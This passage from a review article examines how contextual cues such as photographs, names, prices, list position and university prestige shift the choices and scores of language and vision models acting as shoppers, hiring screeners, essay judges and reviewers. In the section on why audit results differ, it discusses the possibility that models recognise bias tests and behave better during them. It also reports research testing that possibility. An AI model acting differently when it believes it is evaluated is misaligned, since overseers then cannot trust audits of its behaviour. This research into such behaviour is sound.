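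The largest shifts came from information about the user. When the prompt included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, willingness to pay for the club rose 6.4-fold in Llama, 8.5-fold in GPT-4o and about tenfold in Gemini. Three earlier choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the values. The effect of a single cheap example was less predictable. One chosen to make the contrast as clear as possible lowered every value for Llama and Gemini but raised most of GPT-4o's.

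These examples are diagnostic cues, so some shift in this direction is reasonable. Whether three choices justify a tenfold increase depends on how well a traveller's past bookings predict the next one.

Descriptions of the user moved the values even further. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for the club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so large because it was calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which was tiny. Price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, as might be true of a real employee with an unlimited budget, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemini would spend that much on breakfast and cocktails. When the prompt also included three expensive choices, the price coefficient became positive and the calculation no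 longer gave a meaningful result. For a budget-minded student, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so there was no trade-off to measure.

Gemini's values barely changed when Reusens and colleagues reworded the prompt, while Llama's varied widely and sometimes turned negative. A value from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable preference, at least for Llama.

### Treats and practical purchases

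Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked why such cues change a choice. They tested a theory of human choice by Bordalo and colleagues, in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making. Someone in a farm shop may treat a jar of jam as a luxury (*hedonic* consumption), while the same person in a convenience store treats it as a staple (*functional* consumption). The category then determines how much weight they give to quality and price:

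value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price).

If the theory is right, a hedonic cue should make people give more weight to quality and less to price. Their willingness to pay for quality, which is the weight on quality divided by the weight on price, should therefore rise.

The benchmark contains about 140,000 text-only choices between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Five kinds of cue precede the choice, each in a hedonic and a functional version. For example, in one kind the user is either buying a small treat or making an ordinary purchase, and in another the user is paying either with a gift card or from a checking account.

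All 12 language models chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, on average more than twice as often. The treat cue increased premium choices by 248% and the gift card cue by 36%. A user who mentions a treat is giving the model a fairly good hint about what to buy. A gift card is a much weaker hint, because the prompt specified that the user would keep any unspent balance, so a dollar on the card was worth about as much as a dollar in the bank. The gift card should therefore have a smaller effect, but 36% is still a large increase for a change in how someone pays.

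The evidence for the second part of the theory was much weaker. Sun and colleagues varied the premium product's price and quality to measure how strongly each affected the choice in the ten models whose internal scores they could read. The predicted pattern, more weight on quality and less on price, appeared in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue. The pattern was reversed in 12%, and in the other 62% the model became more sensitive to both or less sensitive to both. A hedonic cue often seems to give the premium product a bonus without making the model value quality more relative to price. A willingness-to-pay figure might not reflect that bonus at all.

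Sun and colleagues found better support for the idea that models sort purchases into categories. When eight example purchases preceded a neutral question, changing all eight from functional to hedonic raised premium choices from 49% to 74%. Cues also had the largest effect on products that are neither clearly luxuries nor clearly staples. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a logistic model, adding a fixed bonus to one option's score changes the choice most when the options are nearly tied, and these products may produce more near-ties. But cues also had larger effects on the models' internal scores when the neutral choice was close, which a fixed bonus can't explain.

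Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably reduced the effect. The largest Gemma 3 model in the study was about three times as sensitive to the cues as the smallest, while the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Reasoning before answering increased the effect in two of the four Qwen models and did not reduce it in the others. The study had no human participants, so the comparison with people relies on the theory and on earlier experiments with similar cues.

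### The letter A and the top of the image

Showing several products on one page creates another difficulty, because an agent may pick the first product for its qualities or for its position. Audits of hiring models face the same problem. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects using a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions at random and also varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags. They then estimated the effect of position alone using a logistic choice model with a separate coefficient for each factor.

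All three VLMs in the main experiment favoured the top row. Moving a product there from the bottom row multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A top position can be informative because a real shop may list its most relevant products first. The models disagreed about the columns, however. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two, which can't all be sensible responses to the same layout. An update to Gemini changed its preference from the bottom row to the top one. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position effects persisted when the models received a text list with no images.

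If such effects are stable, a researcher can subtract them and look at what remains. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, did this with ShelfSight, a set of artificial images of supermarket shelves. Each shelf holds 12 products, and a letter from A to L marks each one so that the model can answer with a single letter. Every product appears in every position, and the letters run in reading order, in reverse or at random. The logistic model therefore has enough information to split each option's utility into three parts:

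utility = letter effect + position effect + product effect.

For the three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna), labelling an option A multiplied its odds of being chosen by between 2.3 and 8.8 compared with an average letter. When the labels ran from M to X, M had a much smaller advantage, so the models were responding to the letter A and not just to the first label. The top shelf had 1.9 to 3.3 times the odds of the bottom one, compared with about 1.1 for people choosing from photographs of shelves. Claude and Qwen preferred the top of the image, not the top shelf itself. When Kim and colleagues turned the shelves upside down, both models favoured the physical bottom shelf.

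With these effects separated out, the remaining preferences for products were stable. Kim and colleagues changed the camera angle, mirrored or rotated the image, added price tags, replaced the letters and reworded the question. They then correlated the product effects with those from the ordinary view, correcting for noise. Of the 21 correlations, 17 were above 0.9. The lowest were for GPT-6 Luna, at 0.73 with the shelf upside down and 0.76 with it on its side.

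When the prompt described a specific need, such as checking for a fever, the models chose the one suitable product on 90% to 96% of shelves. This is good evidence that a VLM's choices are not mostly noise or determined by layout. Unwanted effects, such as a preference for the first letter, also carried over from one product category to another, so a researcher can estimate them once and subtract them elsewhere. On real shelf photographs, this correction reduced Qwen's choices of the first letter from 37% to 10%, close to the 9% expected if letters had no effect. Product rankings improved less. Their correlation with the reference ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude and from 0.44 to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna.

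The stability is more compatible with Cherep's results than it first appears, because a new camera angle affects all 12 products at once and leaves their packaging alone, whereas Cherep and colleagues restaged individual items. When Kim and colleagues put a yellow frame around one product, its share of choices rose by a factor of 4.4 to 5.8. Preferences from photographs also agreed only moderately with those from a text list of the same products, with corrected correlations of 0.56 to 0.60. Kim and colleagues infer that the packaging adds information that the names lack. That is probably part of the explanation, but attractive packaging could also lower the correlation by producing a halo effect.

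The models could read the price tags almost perfectly, but with an ordinary shopping request, the effect of price on their choices was indistinguishable from zero. Any willingness to pay calculated from that request would have been meaningless, because the calculation divides by the price effect. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% price rise reduced a product's share of choices by about 2.3% for Qwen and 2.7% for Claude, close to the average of 2.6% in studies of real brand sales, and by 5.6% for GPT-6 Luna.

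### What choices reveal and what prices reveal

A choice depends only on differences between options, so anything that raises the estimated value of every option equally cancels out. If an agent sees five necklaces in front of the same panelled wall, the wall may not affect which one it buys. A model asked to price each necklace might still overprice all five. Baseline error can cancel in the same way, so a model that overprices all jewellery may still choose the better of two chains.

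Choices can expose a bias too small to notice in prices. Suppose two lamps are equally good, and a warm background raises a model's valuation of one by 1%. An agent that always takes the option it values more will buy the lamp with the warm background every time. Someone comparing the model's price estimates would need very many sessions to detect a 1% difference if those estimates vary by 20% or more.

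A large change in choices can therefore correspond to a small amount of money. Raising the chance of choosing an item from 50% to 70% takes a utility gain of 0.85. That gain is worth about $42 if each dollar lowers utility by 0.02, but only $4 if each dollar lowers it by 0.2. Without prices in the experiment, nobody can tell which amount is closer to the effect of Cherep's edits.

A stated price can be compared with what the item later sells for, but no similar check exists for how much a harbour view should be worth to a particular traveller. Choices have a right answer only in special cases, such as when identical products have different prices. Allouah and colleagues included some of these cases, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9% of the time when its price was only slightly lower.

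An older experiment found that a model's choices can conflict with its own estimates. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, showed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, both now obsolete, the past payouts of eight slot machines in fixed pairs. One machine paid about $18 while its partner paid $15, and another paid about $21 while its partner paid $24. When offered new pairs, GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose the $18 machine over the $21 one, as people often do. The bias was stronger in both models when the researchers stated how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. In that version, Llama chose a $33 machine over the $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs.

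The bias disappeared when the models first had to estimate how much each machine would pay. A shopping agent might also benefit from writing down what each item is worth before choosing. But the prompt gave the slot machines' payouts, so the models could work out the right amounts. When an agent estimates a necklace's value from a photograph, the photograph's setting can shift the estimate, and the agent would carry that error into its choice.

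## Faces, names and the value put on job candidates

Someone pricing a necklace from a photograph should use every informative clue, but the law forbids employers to use some clues, however informative they are. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A gap between groups can still be lawful if it comes from job-related qualifications, as Yu, Park and Moon explain in *PopResume* (2026). Most of the experiments below therefore keep the qualifications fixed and change only a photograph, a name or some other personal detail.

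### One résumé, many photographs

*Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest hiring equivalent of the necklace study. The researchers invented a start-up with vacancies for a UI designer, a backend developer and a regulatory affairs specialist, and had GPT-4o write résumés of low and medium quality. They removed personal details and made up the employers and universities so that famous names could not sway the models. Each model answered ten rating questions about a candidate's education, technical skills, experience and communication, then explained its ratings, which were added to give a total score.

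In some runs, the résumé came with a description of a hobby, such as skiing or baking. In others, it came with one of 3,000 computer-generated social media pictures, which showed people in 25 situations, such as in an office or a kitchen. The image generator kept each person's face the same across situations, and all the faces were meant to be good-looking, so the surroundings were the main difference between pictures.

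Pictures generally changed the scores more than hobby descriptions did. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's total rose by 3.5 to 5.7 points, depending on the picture. GPT-4o's total rose by 1.9 points with an office picture and fell by 0.2 with a cooking one. InternVL2.5-26B gave slightly lower scores with every kind of picture. Hobby descriptions changed most models' scores by at most a little over a point, although Llama-3.1-8B took off 4.7 points for baking.

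The picture and text results are not fully comparable. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given both tests, and the texts described only hobbies, while many of the pictures showed people at work. Pictures of hobbies moved GPT-4o's total by at most 0.7 points, no more than the hobby texts did, so its stronger reaction to pictures came from the professional settings. The results for GPT-4o-mini are better evidence that pictures have more effect than text, since hobby pictures raised its total by 0.3 to 1.2 points and every hobby text moved it by less than 0.3.

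Kim and colleagues measured how far the model's explanation departed from the contents of the résumé, and counted a shift in score as a halo effect only if this departure statistically accounted for the whole shift. By that rule GPT-4o-mini has almost no halo effect, even though its scores rose more than GPT-4o's with all 25 kinds of picture. A model's explanation is a poor guide to what produced its score, so the shifts themselves are better evidence than whether they met this rule.

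The comparisons are also between a résumé with a picture and one without, so part of each shift may come from having any picture at all. The gap of about 2.2 points between GPT-4o's scores for the office and the kitchen avoids this problem because both scores involve a picture. In a smaller test with five-second videos of a job interview, GPT-4o-mini's total rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points whether the candidate sat in an office, a café or a house, so for that model having a video mattered much more than the room.

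Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini showed a halo effect from pictures in its education ratings. A résumé states a person's degrees outright, which leaves less for a picture to influence.

### The same face with a beauty filter

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) changed the face and kept the surroundings fixed. They used two photographs of each of 462 people, an original and a version altered by a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Everyone had a neutral expression, identical clothes and a plain background. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

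Seven open models with about 4 to 13 billion parameters received one face at a time and had to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". Each question came in four orderings with three random seeds, so each model answered it twelve times per face. Of the 91 questions, 33 paired a good trait with its opposite to test for the stereotype that Dion and colleagues found in students in 1972.

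For each trait, Gulati and colleagues tested whether the answers differed significantly between filtered and unfiltered faces (p < .01). The filter significantly increased the good answers for all 33 traits in Pixtral, 32 in LLaVA 1.5, 31 in Gemma 3, 30 in Molmo, and 28 each in Phi 3.5, DeepSeek and Qwen2. It significantly increased the bad answers for three other traits in DeepSeek and one other in Qwen2.

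The counts show that the bias is widespread in these models, but not that it is large. With 462 faces in each condition, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. The researchers also picked many of the trait words for their closeness to terms like "attractive" and "ugly", so a random list of traits would probably produce lower counts.

The model has to call a stranger trustworthy or untrustworthy from the face alone, so the test captures only the weak form of the halo effect. An employer would usually supply a résumé as well, and the filter might then matter much less. We can't tell from Kim and colleagues' experiment, because all of its faces were good-looking.

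### What a face does to a salary

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how the race and gender of a face affect the salary a model recommends. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and edited only the faces, making ten versions of each photograph to cover every combination of five racial groups and two genders. Clothes, pose and background stayed almost the same. They then gave a model a portrait, a job title and a short biography, and asked it to recommend an annual salary. They paired every portrait with each of 50 biographies for its occupation, for a total of 24,000 combinations.

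The salaries recommended by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B all varied with the candidate's face. The largest gaps were for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for non-White faces. In other occupations the racial gaps shrank, changed order or reversed. Gender gaps were usually smaller. A few very high salaries can distort these averages, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such outliers, together with the reversals between occupations, can weaken the significance tests on the pooled data. The study is fairly good evidence that a face alone can change a recommended salary, but weaker evidence that any one group receives lower recommendations across jobs.

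In another part of the study, models chose which of two versions of the same person seemed to earn more. The choices were extremely lopsided, generally in favour of White men and against Black women. But this prompt, unlike the salary prompt, told the models to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. The result therefore mainly shows that the models have learned the stereotypes.

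Adding a photograph doesn't always have an effect. Yu and colleagues gave four VLMs images of résumés with and without a computer-generated headshot and estimated the *direct effect* of a candidate's group, meaning the part of a gap in scores that doesn't pass through qualifications, name or address. The headshot noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) reports a small pilot in which multimodal models could identify pictures when asked about them but did not consistently use them when judging candidates. The pictures were deliberately out of place and the researchers treated the pilot as a technical check, so it is weak evidence about ordinary portraits. Still, it shows that finding no effect may only mean that the model ignored the picture.

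### What a name does to an offer

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), first released in 2024, is the best-known audit of names and money. The researchers mainly tested a version of GPT-4 that is now obsolete. They wrote 42 prompts, inserted 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or White men or women, and ran every combination 100 times, producing 168,000 answers.

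In some of the prompts, the user wanted to buy a bicycle, car or house from a named person and asked for an opening offer. When the prompt gave no other details, GPT-4 suggested considerably lower offers for a bicycle or car if the seller's name was associated with Black people. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men. Adding the make, model and year narrowed these gaps. For houses, however, adding a description created a racial gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

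Including a reference price in the prompt made the offers almost identical. For a 2015 Honda Accord, for example, the prompt gave a published valuation of $15,000. When the prompt asked for a starting salary for a security guard, software developer or lawyer, the reference figure was the candidate's previous pay. Reference figures removed the gaps in most of the audit's scenarios.

This is what we would expect if models rely on a name when they have little other information. The reference figure is an informative anchor that pulls every offer towards the same amount. Previous pay is a riskier anchor than a published car price, because real candidates who have suffered discrimination may have been paid less. This difference did not arise in the study by Salinas and colleagues, which gave every candidate for a job the same previous salary.

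In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found smaller gaps in a much larger set of salary estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral each estimated salaries while playing two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training.

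Every model, in both roles, gave the male version a higher average estimate, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent. The gender gaps were small compared with some other effects of the prompt. For example, switching Mistral's role from recruiter to senior expert lowered its average estimate by $9,310.

A technical lead may earn more than a people manager, so part of the gap could be a reasonable inference from the phrases. To separate the effect of the name line from that of the phrases, Keita and colleagues paired each gender's name line with the other gender's phrases in 300 of the résumés. The table shows how much the male name line and the male phrases each raised the ordinary recruiter's estimates.

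| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male phrases | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The first column is the clearest evidence of bias because nothing in it is relevant to the job. In the senior expert role, the name line had a detectable effect only in Llama, where it was 1.99%. The fairness training might explain this, but the two roles also differed in experience and working methods.

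### A large test that found no gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and got a very different result. Their study covered 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests concerned job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, and used names that signalled race and gender. Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four.

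The 36 planned comparisons covered three domains, three question formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the main hiring comparison, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This small advantage may be real, but the data showed no sign of the penalty that older audits found.

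A small study can miss a real effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran ran *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a margin chosen in advance. They took their margins from Lukk's (2026) study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. For hiring, the data ruled out a Black–White gap in ratings of 0.084 points or more, just under the margin of 0.090. They also ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of 0.052 places or more, against a margin of 0.067.

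The ranking result depended on 12,000 extra candidate slots, which the researchers added after seeing their first estimate. It also applies only to hiring. The rankings of loan applicants and patients were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting artificial disparities in the patient rankings. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the last estimate included zero. The method can therefore reliably detect a large bias, but not one as small as those in dispute.

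The candidates' order affected their rankings about as much as their demographics did. Being first on the list raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference could be due to chance. An employer who worries about the demographic effect has equal reason to shuffle the list.

### Why the results differ

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back candidates who were identical apart from their names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose candidates with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-associated names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. This is strong evidence about the later models, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model in the comparison.

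Which gender a model favors depends on what it is asked to decide, not only on the model's age. In Gao and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 called back women 2.12 points more often than men. The DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' study estimated higher salaries for men. A company that checked only its callback decisions could therefore miss a bias in its pay offers, even one in the opposite direction.

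Another possibility is that models recognise a bias test and behave better during it. There is good reason to suspect that models' stated views differ from their behaviour. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; journal version 2025), Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 appeared unbiased on three standard benchmarks but still showed bias in less direct tests. In one of these, a word association test, a model might receive the names John and Sara and match them with words such as "professional" and "kitchen", as *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes it. Models that passed explicit tests also relied on stereotypes when choosing between two candidates.

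Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings test this explanation well because some made their purpose obvious and others disguised it. In the obvious version, the same application appeared under four names. The models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked later about the purpose of the request, they described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. But they also ranked all four equally when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are correct for identical qualifications, so they don't show that a model was hiding a preference.

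In the disguised version, the applications differed in quality and the names were spread evenly across them. The models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests, and Vohra and Ravikiran still detected no demographic gap, so it is unlikely that they found no gap in hiring because the models recognized the test. Recognition could still distort other audits, especially those that show a model the same application under several names. Asking models about a test's purpose can also be misleading. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the listed answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast.

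Keita and colleagues' full gap also includes the effect of gendered phrases, while Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names. The two studies hardly conflict on GPT-4o-mini, where the name line alone had no detectable effect on salary. The other three models in Keita and colleagues' experiment did respond to the name line, but Vohra and Ravikiran asked for whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 rather than salaries, and a difference of 1% or 2% in a candidate's apparent worth might rarely change such a rating. Vohra and Ravikiran's applications also contained full professional or financial details, whereas the name was almost the only information about the seller in Salinas and colleagues' barest prompts.

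Photographs may be the most important difference, because they show age, looks, clothes and surroundings as well as the race and gender that a name hints at. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply to photographs. One of their models, Kimi K3, was also tested in the necklace study. Its hiring ratings favoured Black names by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but it priced the same chain more than three times as high in the formal photograph as in the recycling-yard one.

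## Quality scores given by AI judges

Beyond those hiring experiments, people now ask language models to grade essays, review scientific papers, rate photographs and mark the answers of other models. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. It often works from a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that developers use these judgments in benchmarks and as training rewards.

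The halo effect can bias these scores in two ways. A judge that gives an essay a high score for its argument may raise its grammar score as a result. Or something outside the work, such as the author's university, may raise or lower every score. Halo between criteria is harder to isolate because, as Cooper objected, good qualities really do go together.

### One criterion colouring another

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) is the most thorough attempt to address that objection. In this audit, twelve models from four developers graded 2,377 student essays, three times each. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Only 11 models graded the English essays because Claude Sonnet 4 became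 unavailable partway through. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the decision rules before collecting the data.

On the Portuguese essays, each judge gave all five scores in a single answer, and the scores correlated with one another at .48 to .79, depending on the judge. These correlations don't by themselves show a strong halo effect, because students who argue well also tend to write grammatically, and the human scores for the same essays correlated at .64.

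*Residual halo* is the correlation that remains after removing real differences in quality and the judge's strictness. Sunkavalli estimated it with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. The model predicts how likely a judge is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = essay quality − judge strictness − criterion difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for score *k*

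Here *P*ₖ is the probability of the *k*th score on the scale, and the repetition effect allows for differences between the three rounds of grading. The fitted model gives an expected score for every combination of essay, judge and criterion. Suppose the expected scores from a strict judge are 120 for grammar and 110 for argument, but the judge gives 160 for both. Both scores are too high, even after allowing for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. Sunkavalli divided each difference between the actual and expected scores by its expected spread, correlated the results across essays for each pair of criteria, and averaged the ten correlations. A judge's residual halo is large if its scores for different criteria tend to be too high together on some essays and too low together on others.

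This is a much better measure than the raw correlation, but it still captures more than the halo effect. The model gives each essay a single quality value, so if grammar is more closely correlated with vocabulary than with argument, some of that real correlation stays in the residuals. A judge that correctly rewards merit the other raters missed will also appear to score too high on several criteria at once.

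In the planned comparison, the judges appeared to have at least as much halo as trained people. Their residual halo averaged .264 (range .15 to .49), compared with .148 for trained raters who had scored two of the English essay sets on separate traits. The difference exceeded the preset margin of .10 by only .016. The judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays, so the comparison also mixed two kinds of essay and two rubrics. The human figure varied widely between the two sets, from .00 to .07 for the raters of one to .26 for those of the other.

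After an independent reviewer pointed out the mismatch, Sunkavalli had the 11 remaining judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. Sunkavalli then fitted one Rasch model per set to the scores from both groups, and the result reversed.

| Essay set | Residual halo of judges, range | Judges' median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
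| ASAP set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Only two judges, both on set 8, exceeded even the less halo-prone one.

The human raters' halo values rose from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59 when AI judges were added to the statistical model, although the human scores had not changed. The higher values therefore don't show that people have more halo than language models. Part of the rise is probably arithmetic. If an essay's quality is the average over *N* raters whose personal impressions are independent and equally variable, each rater's own impression is part of that average. Subtracting the average then removes 1/*N* of the impression's variance, which is half with two human raters but only a thirteenth with 11 judges and two people. The planned comparison took the human figure from a model that contained only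 people and the judges' figure from a model with all 12 judges, so it probably understated the human raters' halo.

The second comparison avoids this problem but may have another. If language models tend to agree with one another, the estimated quality of an essay is mostly their opinion, and a person who disagrees with them will seem too generous or too harsh on every trait. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed more with one another than with human labels on all seven of their datasets with graded scales. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and concedes that perhaps nobody would have asked for a second check if the planned comparison had given the opposite result.

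A practical remedy is to score each criterion in a separate call. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Portuguese essays, median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, with decreases for five of the six judges. The test was small and not part of the original plan, but the result has a plausible explanation. When a judge gives all its scores in one answer, it produces each score from text that already contains the earlier ones, which can act as anchors. A grammar score that is high by chance could then raise the rest. Separate calls prevent this, but the judge still reads the whole essay each time, so a general impression can still influence every score and may account for some of the remaining .16.

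A smaller halo effect doesn't necessarily make scores more accurate, and Sunkavalli doesn't compare the accuracy of the two methods. Rao and Callison-Burch used both methods with three language-model judges on about 5,000 judgements. Their main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifiers stayed the same, which gives little reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

### Strict and lenient judges

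Strictness turned out to be a larger problem than halo. The table shows seven of Sunkavalli's 12 judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Difference from human scores (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .15 |
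| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .20 |

On average, the most lenient judge scored the same essays 219 points higher than the strictest. Yet all 12 correlations with the human scores were between .47 and .56, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but scored 147 points below the human average, which a school choosing a judge by correlation might not notice. Nova 2 Lite came closest to the human average but had the most residual halo.

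The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the people who gave them. It is therefore uncertain which judge is too strict, but the 219-point spread is the same either way. On the English essays, the two trained raters of each set differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the 11 judges covered 15% to 33% of it. Because 11 raters will naturally cover a wider range than two, Sunkavalli compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

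Strictness in grading is the equivalent of baseline error. It does no harm when one judge ranks all the essays, but it matters a great deal when there is a fixed pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on the human score. Strictness can also change between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so if a school switched versions between terms, its students' work would seem to get much worse.

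The halo effect can hide differences between qualities that a judge scores separately. A student with good grammar and a weak argument may get middling scores for both, and correcting the judge's average will not recover the difference.

### A famous university or investor

In peer review, the author's university is a contextual cue comparable to the blazer in the necklace study. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine language models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The models rated the papers from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared each paper's ratings between the two groups of universities.

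Between 65% and 97% of comparisons were ties, depending on the model and on whether the conference had accepted the papers. In the rest, the highly ranked university won more often than it lost for all nine models. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, where the highly ranked university won 25.2% of comparisons on accepted papers and lost 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

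Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a *soft rating* for the seven open models, which is the average of the ten possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. In Ministral 8B, switching from whole-number to soft ratings raised the highly ranked university's share of wins for accepted papers from 4.3% to 68.6%, while the lower-ranked university won 26.6% by soft rating. The researchers suggest that safety training may be masking a strong hidden bias. A simpler explanation is that whole-number ratings hide small differences. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so 6.31 counts as a win over 6.30, and the share of wins measures how consistent a preference is but not how large.

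Decisions near the acceptance threshold are easier to interpret. QwQ-32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they came from a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers when they came from a highly ranked university and 7.9% when they came from a lower-ranked one. All nine models also gave higher ratings more often to an author with 100 publications in top venues than to one with none.

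Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the effect in points rather than wins, using only GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They had the model assess ten papers from the journal *PNAS* as both editor and reviewer, with 40 invented names and four real universities. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The change also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference, but had no detectable effect on how often the editor rejected papers outright.

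One result for women remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The rejection penalty for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones. All ten papers had already passed peer review, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on borderline papers, but they haven't tested any.

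The university may be a diagnostic cue for the model, because a reviewer can't rerun the experiments in a paper and a laboratory's reputation may be some evidence that the data are sound. Howell and colleagues reject this explanation because the text of the paper was identical in every condition. The researchers knew that, having assigned the universities at random, but the model saw only one version of the paper. Some of the reviews in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study openly cited affiliation as evidence. One included the comment "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", and another cited the University of Lagos as a hint that resources might have been short.

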